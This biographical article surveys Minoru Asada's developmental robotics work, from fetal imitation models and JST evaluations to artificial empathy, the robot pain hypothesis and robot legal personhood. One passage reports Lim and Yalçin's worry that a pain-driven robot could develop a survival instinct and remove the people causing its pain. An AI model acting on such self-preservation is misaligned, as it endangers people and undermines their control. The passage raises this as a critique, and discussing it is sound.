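Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns copy an adult who opens his mouth or sticks out his tongue. To do this, a baby would have to match what it sees to a part of its own body that it has felt but never seen. In a 2009 conference paper listed in JST's *Publications*, Wei Song, Inui and Naohiro Takemura proposed a neural network model of how this matching could begin in the womb.

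1. The fetus moves its arms, and its hand often lands on its face, as in Kuniyoshi's simulation.
2. Each landing produces two sensations at once, one in the finger and one in the face. Touching the wall of the womb produces only the first. This "double touch" therefore marks the thing touched as part of the fetus's own body.
3. As the finger lands on different places, the pairs of sensations carry information about how the face is laid out, with two eyes above a nose and a mouth.
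4. The model assumes that some connection already exists between the brain areas for touch and for vision. Through this connection the felt layout forms a visual image of a face, although the fetus has seen nothing.
5. After birth, the baby sees a face that fits the image. An opening mouth corresponds to the place in the image that belongs to the baby's own mouth, and the baby can move that part of itself.

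The model depends most on step 4. Double touch can teach the fetus where its mouth is, but without the connection to vision it would have no expectation of how a mouth looks. The model therefore still assumes something inborn, though a link between two senses is a smaller assumption than a picture of a face. JST's evaluators similarly said that Kuniyoshi's models mixed parts based on biology with parts the researchers had simply put in, which made it hard to tell which were essential. Psychologists still disagree about whether newborns imitate faces at all. If newborns do not, the model explains an ability they lack, although it could still help to explain why they prefer to look at faces.

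### The evaluations

The same four-person panel evaluated the project twice for JST and gave it the top overall grade, A+, both times. Miwako Doi of Toshiba chaired the panel, and the other members were Masahiro Fujita of Sony, the roboticist Hajime Asama and the child neurologist Masaya Segawa.

The evaluators' first report, JST's *ERATO 浅田共創知能システムプロジェクト中間評価報告書*, followed a hearing in February 2009. They compared CB2's value for repeatable psychological experiments to that of brain scanning, and were pleased that the University of California, San Diego, was starting a project based on the robot. But they found that the social group's studies read like a list of separate cases, and that findings about human development were not always used in designing the robots.

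The final report, JST's *ERATO 浅田共創知能システムプロジェクト事後評価報告書*, again gives the highest mark in every category and praises the robots, the fetal simulation and the number of publications. The panel still had reservations. It warned that this kind of research could break up into scattered examples, and asked the researchers to keep the project's overall goal in mind. It wrote that five years had not produced solid results, which it attributed to the nature of the research. It also wanted a clearer definition of "sociality", because without one it was difficult to know what a robot for studying it should be able to do.

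The panel's last criticism was that most of the models learned at a fixed age. One robot represented a child of a few months learning to crawl and another a nine-month-old with a rattle, but no model covered the change from one to the other. In a real child, the body and brain change slowly during learning, and the panel asked for research on that process. Without it, the project had done useful work on learning in childlike machines but had mostly not studied development.

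JST followed up on the project some years later in *ERATO「浅田共創知能システム」プロジェクト 追跡評価報告書*, an evaluation with figures up to December 2016. The reviewers credited the project with opening up cognitive developmental robotics as a field, which was generous, since the 2001 paper and parallel work abroad came first. They had firmer evidence of its practical effects, because members had started several large successor projects and companies were selling robots that came out of the project.

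The reviewers counted 119 papers published after the project ended, six of them among the most cited 10%. If JST used the usual definition, which compares papers from the same field and year, an average set of 119 papers would have about twelve in that top 10%. The reviewers did not draw this conclusion, and thought the research was of a high international standard, pointing to 112 invited talks at international conferences.

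They were more critical of progress on the original aim. The researchers had dispersed, and collaboration between disciplines had faded. Their findings about development were fragmentary, and they had not tested their new hypotheses enough. It was unclear how far doctors, psychologists or educators had accepted the results, or what the robots had revealed that older methods could not. The findings were also not ready for use in treating autism or other developmental disorders. These gaps are serious because the programme justified building robots partly by what they would teach us about children.

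The project's robots also had a competitor in iCub, a child-sized humanoid developed in Europe, which Metta and colleagues (2010) described as an open platform for research on cognitive development. In their final report, Asada's evaluators had asked for the project's robots to become established platforms of the same kind.

### The two-year-old that did not arrive

According to the 2009 news story, Asada's goal was for CB2 to speak in basic sentences within about two years and to match the intelligence of a two-year-old child. Over the coming decades, he expected a "robo species" with learning abilities between those of humans and other primates.

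The project ended in March 2011, almost exactly two years later, and CB2 had not learned to talk like a two-year-old. In its final evaluation, JST credited CB2 with the rising experiments and other physical interaction. According to the project page, the researchers had implemented the functions of motor development up to the age of two, but they had spread this work over several robots. Their research on language consisted of separate models, for example of how infants imitate sounds or learn words that sound like what they mean, and nobody had combined these into a robot that could hold a simple conversation and walk across the room.

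The story gives the goal in the reporter's words, so Asada may have put it more cautiously. It was still a poor forecast for a robot that could not stand up by itself. The evaluation panel had held its hearing two months before the story appeared, and had then noted that work on models of the infant brain had only just begun.

### Honours and offices

Asada joined the board of the Japanese Society of Baby Science in 2002. He became a fellow of the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2003 and of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2005. According to GESDA's profile, the IEEE cited his "Contributions to Robot Learning and Applications", a description that fits his work of the 1990s better than the ERATO project he was just starting.

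In 2006 Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) gave Asada an award in its innovation category, and in 2007 he shared the Okawa Publications Prize with Kuniyoshi. Three more distinctions came in 2008, according to Osaka University. A video of CB2 won its makers a $1,000 prize at a symposium on robot learning in August, the Robotics Society of Japan made him a fellow in September, and he received a Good Design Award in November for VoCal, short for "Vivid Oral Conversation through Acquiring Language".

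Asada also chaired three international conferences in Osaka: the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL) in 2005, the conference on the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior (SAB) in 2008, and the IEEE's humanoid robotics conference, Humanoids, in 2012. ICDL had grown out of the workshop that Weng organised in 2000.

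## Later research, posts and the argument for robots that feel pain, 2012 to 2026

The ERATO project's evaluators had asked for research on how one stage of development turns into the next. From 2012 Asada led another government-funded project that took the constructive approach, under the name constructive developmental science. In the same period he began to argue that robots could learn to share people's feelings, and by 2019 he had developed this into a proposal to give robots a sense of pain.

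### Movement that nobody programmed

In 2017, Park, Mori, Okuyama and Asada published a model that connected a body to a network of neural oscillators (model nerve cells that produce a rhythm on their own). The oscillators move the body, and the body's senses feed back into the oscillators. Without anyone specifying a movement, the system settles into one motion, passes through an unstable phase and settles into another.

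Asada (2019) explained in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* that the network's activity split into many small, loosely linked groups during a stable motion. During an unstable one, most of it joined into one large group with strong links to the cells that sense and move the body. These groups were distinct from the network's wiring.

The model suggests how a fetus or newborn could produce varied movements before it has any goals. Asada also proposed that the two kinds of activity might correspond to very primitive unconscious and conscious states. The simulation shows that a network can be more or less tightly coupled, but it does not test whether tight coupling is linked to consciousness.

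### Affetto

Asada's main robot of this period was Affetto, an android child that he and Hisashi Ishihara developed from 2011. They published a paper in 2015 on its upper body, which has 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and runs on compressed air, as CB2 did.

Much of the later work concerned the face. Ishihara, Asada and colleagues looked for simple rules that describe how skin flows across the lower part of a human face, and in 2021 they compared the lines of flow on android and human faces. Osaka University's list of his papers also includes studies of how the feel of a robot's skin affects the personality people attribute to it.

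### Reservoirs and brain-like hardware

With Yuji Kawai and Jihoon Park, Asada also worked on reservoir computing, a way of training neural networks that leaves most of the network alone. In its usual form, the network's state *x* changes according to

x(t + 1) = tanh( W x(t) + V u(t) )
y(t) = R x(t)

where *u* is the input and *y* the output. The connections *W* and *V* are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the readout *R*. The fixed part, the reservoir, acts as a short memory, because its present state still carries traces of recent inputs.

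This works only if the effect of the network's starting state eventually fades, a condition known as the echo state property. For example, if two copies of a single cell follow the simplified rule x(t + 1) = w x(t) + u(t) and receive the same input from starting values 1 apart, the gap between them after ten steps is w¹⁰. For w = 0.5 the gap is about 0.001, so the state depends almost entirely on the input. For w = 1.1 the gap has grown to 2.6. Kawai, Park and Asada reported in 2019 that a "small-world" arrangement, similar to that in brains, strengthens the echo state property and helps signals to spread. In this arrangement, most connections are local and a few reach far across the network.

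The wiring a network has before any learning affects what it can learn, which connects this work to development. In a November 2023 paper, Kawai and Asada described a reservoir that learned movements by adjusting connections between active cells according to reward, a return to Asada's older subject of learning by trial and error. In another 2023 paper, Park, Kawai and Asada studied a network whose connections change with the timing of its cells' signals, and found that an imbalance between excitation and inhibition made its activity less complex. Researchers have long suspected such an imbalance in autism. These models deal with the conditions for learning, but not with the long process of development that the evaluators had asked about.

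From 2018 Asada also led a project on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware that works somewhat like nerve tissue, for NEDO, a Japanese agency that funds industrial technology. His partners included Kuniyoshi in Tokyo and researchers at Hitachi. In slides from June 2020, Asada described the method as a cycle of identifying a principle in the brain and body, building it, learning about biology from the result, and using that to build again. The project studied reservoirs made from tiny magnetic oscillators instead of simulated cells. Asada also saw a link with soft robots. Like a reservoir, a soft body that bends and rebounds holds traces of what has just happened to it, so it could do part of the reservoir's computation and save energy.

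### The stages of artificial empathy

Asada set out his theory of artificial empathy in *Development of artificial empathy*, which appeared online in 2014, and in a longer survey the next year. He defined empathy narrowly, as forming a representation of another's emotional state in one's own body while being aware of what caused it. To meet this definition, a robot must have some sense of its own bodily condition and be able to tell itself from others.

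He therefore tied the growth of empathy to the growth of a self. At first, the robot does not distinguish itself from others. It then separates self from non-self, becomes aware of itself and learns to distinguish itself from others completely. After that, it can regard itself as if it were another person and regulate its emotions from that viewpoint. In the last stage, it controls its emotions according to whether someone belongs to its own group. Emotional contagion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's, comes early in this sequence, before empathy that involves understanding another's situation.

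Zhu and Luo (2023) point out in *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* that the order follows the primatologist Frans de Waal's "Russian doll" model, in which later forms of empathy enclose earlier ones. They also report that the developmental approach is now widespread in work on artificial empathy. The last stage in the order poses a problem for a theory of how robots might become moral, because people often treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and a robot that copied human development faithfully could learn to do the same.

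Asada's group had models for parts of the sequence. The most important, by Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), concerned mirror neurons, which were first found in monkeys and fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. In the model, a robot starts with blurred vision and cannot tell its own movements from someone else's, so it links the sight of either to its own motor commands. As its vision sharpens, it learns to tell them apart, but the early links remain, so seeing another's movement still activates the robot's command for that movement.

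Another model began with only pleasure and displeasure and acquired happiness, surprise, anger and other emotions through exchanges with a caregiver. A third estimated people's emotions and generated its own expressions.

### The pain hypothesis

In the 2019 paper, Asada added pain as the starting point. He proposed that a nervous system for pain is a key component in forming a robot's conscious mind, and set out five steps from there to morality. Some of these steps have much more work supporting them than others.

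| Step in the hypothesis | What existed in 2019 | What was conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A robot with a pain nervous system feels pain | A soft sensor that distinguishes a rub from a blow | That the robot feels anything |
| 2. Through a mirror neuron system, it feels pain in others | A model that links others' movements to its own | The same link for pain |
| 3. Emotional contagion, empathy and compassion develop | Separate models of sharing, recognising and expressing emotions | One robot that goes through all the stages |
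| 4. A basic morality emerges | A diagram of how a robot might learn to relieve others' pain | The learning itself |
| 5. The robot can act morally and deserves moral consideration | Nothing | The whole step |

The sensor contains a disc of rubber filled with iron particles, embedded in soft silicone above four flat coils. Pressing the silicone moves the disc, and iron near a coil changes the coil's inductance, an electrical property that a circuit can measure. A push straight down brings the disc closer to all four coils, while a sideways push brings it closer to some than to others, so the four readings give the force in three directions. Striking the sensor with a hammer produced a much sharper peak than rubbing it with a finger.

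Asada planned to feed these signals into a circuit modelled on the human one. In people, some brain areas process the place and strength of a pain, while its unpleasantness depends on others, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. According to Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall's 1965 gate theory, rubbing a bruise helps because ordinary touch can partly block pain signals in the spinal cord. Asada's robot would learn to avoid blows and to rub the spot where it was hit, and would store its pain together with what it saw at the time. If it later saw someone else in a similar situation, it would recall the memory, share the emotion and act to reduce the other's pain.

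Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin had already designed a robot with artificial pain that pulled back from harmful contact, to make work alongside people safer. Asada added an account of how a robot's own pain could lead to concern for others, drawing partly on a brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues (2004). When participants in the study saw a loved one in pain, brain areas that process the unpleasantness of pain became active, but those that process its location and intensity did not.

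That finding exposes a weakness in the evidence for the hypothesis. The sensor measures where and how hard something hits the robot, but Singer's participants did not share that part of pain. Asada had represented the part they did share only as boxes in a diagram. He said connecting the two was the first technical problem to solve, and described the part of his account about moral behaviour as "a story of fantasy".

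The mirror neuron model does not easily fill the gap either. Blurred vision can make two moving hands look alike, but another person's pain has no appearance of its own. The robot would have to recognise it from the situation or the person's face, and would then rely mostly on its memory of similar situations.

### Does detecting damage amount to suffering?

Asada presented the next step in February 2020 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His group had linked the touch sensors to Affetto, whose face could now show emotional expressions in response to touch and pain signals. He suggested that robots able to recognise others' pain could help care for elderly people.

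The most direct objection in Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain* (2020) came from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who compared the system to a robot that smiles when someone talks to it. Both communicate something to a person, he said, but that is "not the same thing" as a machine designed to compute some kind of internal experience. He and his colleague Kingson Man had, however, proposed that artificial feeling might arise in machines programmed to have something like a mental state.

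Damasio was right about the robot of 2020, and Asada's own paper is consistent with his view, since it lists the emotional side of pain as unfinished. It is harder to say what would count as finishing it. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), Lim and Yalçin consider a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It detects a threat to its own functioning and acts to remove it, yet few people would say it has feelings. Lim and Yalçin suggest passing such signals through a central component modelled on the insula, and letting the robot acquire its emotional responses through a childhood with human caregivers, for which they cite Asada's work as a foundation. But they accept that a programmed table of bad states and reactions would probably not produce feelings. Asada's hypothesis offers no test to distinguish a robot in pain from one that only behaves as if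 it were.

In *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics in Robots*, Pitti (2018) agreed with Asada that a robot should learn ethics through its body and its dealings with people, instead of following rules written by engineers. He discussed Asada's architecture among others, but called such architectures "still speculative".

Progress in AI has also weakened one practical reason for building robots that feel pain. In 2019 Asada argued that deep learning mainly links sensory data to labels and lacks the strong connection with movement that consciousness requires. Language models, which have no body and no sense of pain, have since learned to produce what Lim and Yalçin call impressive linguistic empathy. A machine may therefore not need to feel pain to respond suitably to a distressed person. If so, Asada's case depends on the claim that real empathy requires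 feeling, and on the physical help that a robot can give but a chatbot cannot.

### Is it right to build a machine that suffers?

Lim and Yalçin call creating robots that can feel pain "morally fraught", because it resembles inflicting pain on them, and ask whether the benefit could justify the harm. They also warn that a machine driven to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct. It might try to remove the sources of its pain, including the people who want its empathy.

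Asada had addressed part of this in 2019, when he wrote that a robot able to relieve others' pain might have a right to moral treatment in return. He added that its behaviour could satisfy Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. The first point concerns how people should treat such a robot once it exists, not whether they should build it.

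The second is doubtful, because nothing in the five steps makes the robot put another's pain ahead of its own when the two conflict. If it learns to reduce the distress it shares with someone else, it can also do so by looking away. The final report of Asada's later project on robots and law, published by JST, acknowledges a related difficulty: many factors affect the threshold at which a robot should act, and setting it would not be easy.

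### Autonomy and legal personhood

That project ran from October 2017 to March 2021 and examined whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a person. Asada led it, and Tatsuhiko Inatani of Kyoto University led the legal research. The project also led to Asada's argument about free will, the subject of *Rethinking Autonomy of Humans and Robots* (Asada, 2020).

According to JST's summary of Asada's articles on machine autonomy, holding machines to a strict biological standard makes it easy to deny that they are autonomous, but ends the discussion too early. He held that free will is an illusion and that neuroscience clearly shows the conscious mind making up a consistent story about processes it did not control. If humans are not purely autonomous either, people and machines differ in degree.

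He also pointed out an irony in the word, since the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body and contributes to emotion, works mostly without conscious control. A designer can build its counterpart into a robot as reflexes. Deliberate action needs a concept of self, but it also becomes automatic with practice.

Asada overstated the neuroscience, since researchers and philosophers still dispute what such findings imply about free will. His conclusion that autonomy comes in degrees doesn't depend on those findings, because one person's reflexes, habits and deliberate choices already differ in how autonomous they are. But the conclusion is little help in judging how much autonomy any existing robot has.

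The legal group decided against legal personhood for robots for the time being. Humans have legal personality because they are born, and a test based on the essence of personhood might exclude some of them. Company law can already deal with compensation and with acting on another's behalf, and manufacturers could use robot "persons" to escape liability. The group preferred to extend strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without proof that it was careless, and to borrow from agreements that defer a company's prosecution.

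*Artificial Pain*, a workshop version of the 2019 paper, had added a sixth step to Asada's theory, in which society considers a legal system for robots and AI. But the project's report said that robots with a sense of ethics were so far off that discussing the law for existing AI was more productive. It also called the pain model conceptual and said its effectiveness had yet to be tested.

### Whom people blame

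As part of the same project, Kawai, Tomohito Miyake, Park, Asada and two colleagues published an experiment on blame in *Scientific Reports* in July 2023. According to JST's report, participants and a robot repeatedly played a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. The researchers controlled the robot's choices so that the game ended badly. Participants then said how far they or the robot had caused the failure and who was responsible. They also rated the robot's capacity to act autonomously and its capacity to feel.

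Participants who rated the robot as more capable of autonomous action were less inclined to see it, and more inclined to see themselves, as the cause. Those who rated it as having more feeling held it more responsible, possibly because selfishness seems worse in someone who can feel. The size of the loss made no difference.

These are correlations, and the result may depend on the task, according to the report. If apparent feeling makes people hold a robot more responsible, a face that can express pain, like Affetto's, could shift blame from the company that made the robot to the robot itself, which feels nothing.

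In a separate online survey, the project showed people films of fictional accidents involving a conversation robot, a self-driving car and a powered suit. Respondents held the robot less responsible than its user or maker. They tended to think the maker should apologize and give an explanation rather than face a criminal penalty.

### Offices and recent years

Asada held his regular chair at Osaka until 31 March 2019, and the next day he became a specially appointed professor at the university's Institute for Open and Transdisciplinary Research Initiatives. Since April 2021 he has also been vice-president of the International Professional University of Technology in Osaka, according to Osaka University. CiNet also lists him as strategic adviser to Osaka University's Symbiotic Intelligent System Research Center and a visiting professor at Chubu University. Some notices still give his old title,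 and an outdated line in Osaka University's own record lists the chair as current.

In 2019 he became the 19th president of the Robotics Society of Japan, for a two-year term. In his *Inaugural address of the President of RSJ (2019-2020)*, he called for robotics to absorb philosophy, psychology, ethics and law into a single discipline, with "constructive anthropology" as its core idea. He took an example from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek: images of a fetus can force parents to make grave decisions that earlier generations never faced. Engineers therefore need to think about the values a technology creates as well as how it works.

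In April 2020 the society set up a committee on robot law and ethics, chaired by Inatani. Its members included lawyers, philosophers and the novelist Hideaki Sena (Inatani and Asada, 2021, *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書*). In March 2021 Asada announced that the society's journal would accept papers in a new humanities and society category, according to the society's press release. He also became vice-president of the Japanese Society of Baby Science in 2020. His awards after 2012 were mostly shared prizes for papers and presentations, including a research award from RoboCup's Japanese committee in 2013.

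His interest in care for older people predated the pain hypothesis. In Robohub's *Academic and industry collaboration (Part 3)* (2013), he said that soft, sensor-equipped skin developed for research on infants could also cover furniture and walls in homes for the elderly to protect residents from injury.

Asada was still defending the pain hypothesis in a November 2023 talk at the University of Maryland, where he had been a visiting researcher in the 1980s. The abstract of Asada (2023), *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*, follows the same steps but phrases several as questions, including whether robots can use a sense of pain to understand pain in others and whether empathy and a basic morality can emerge. In August 2026 the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society released an interview with him in IEEE.tv's *RAS Interview Series* (2026).
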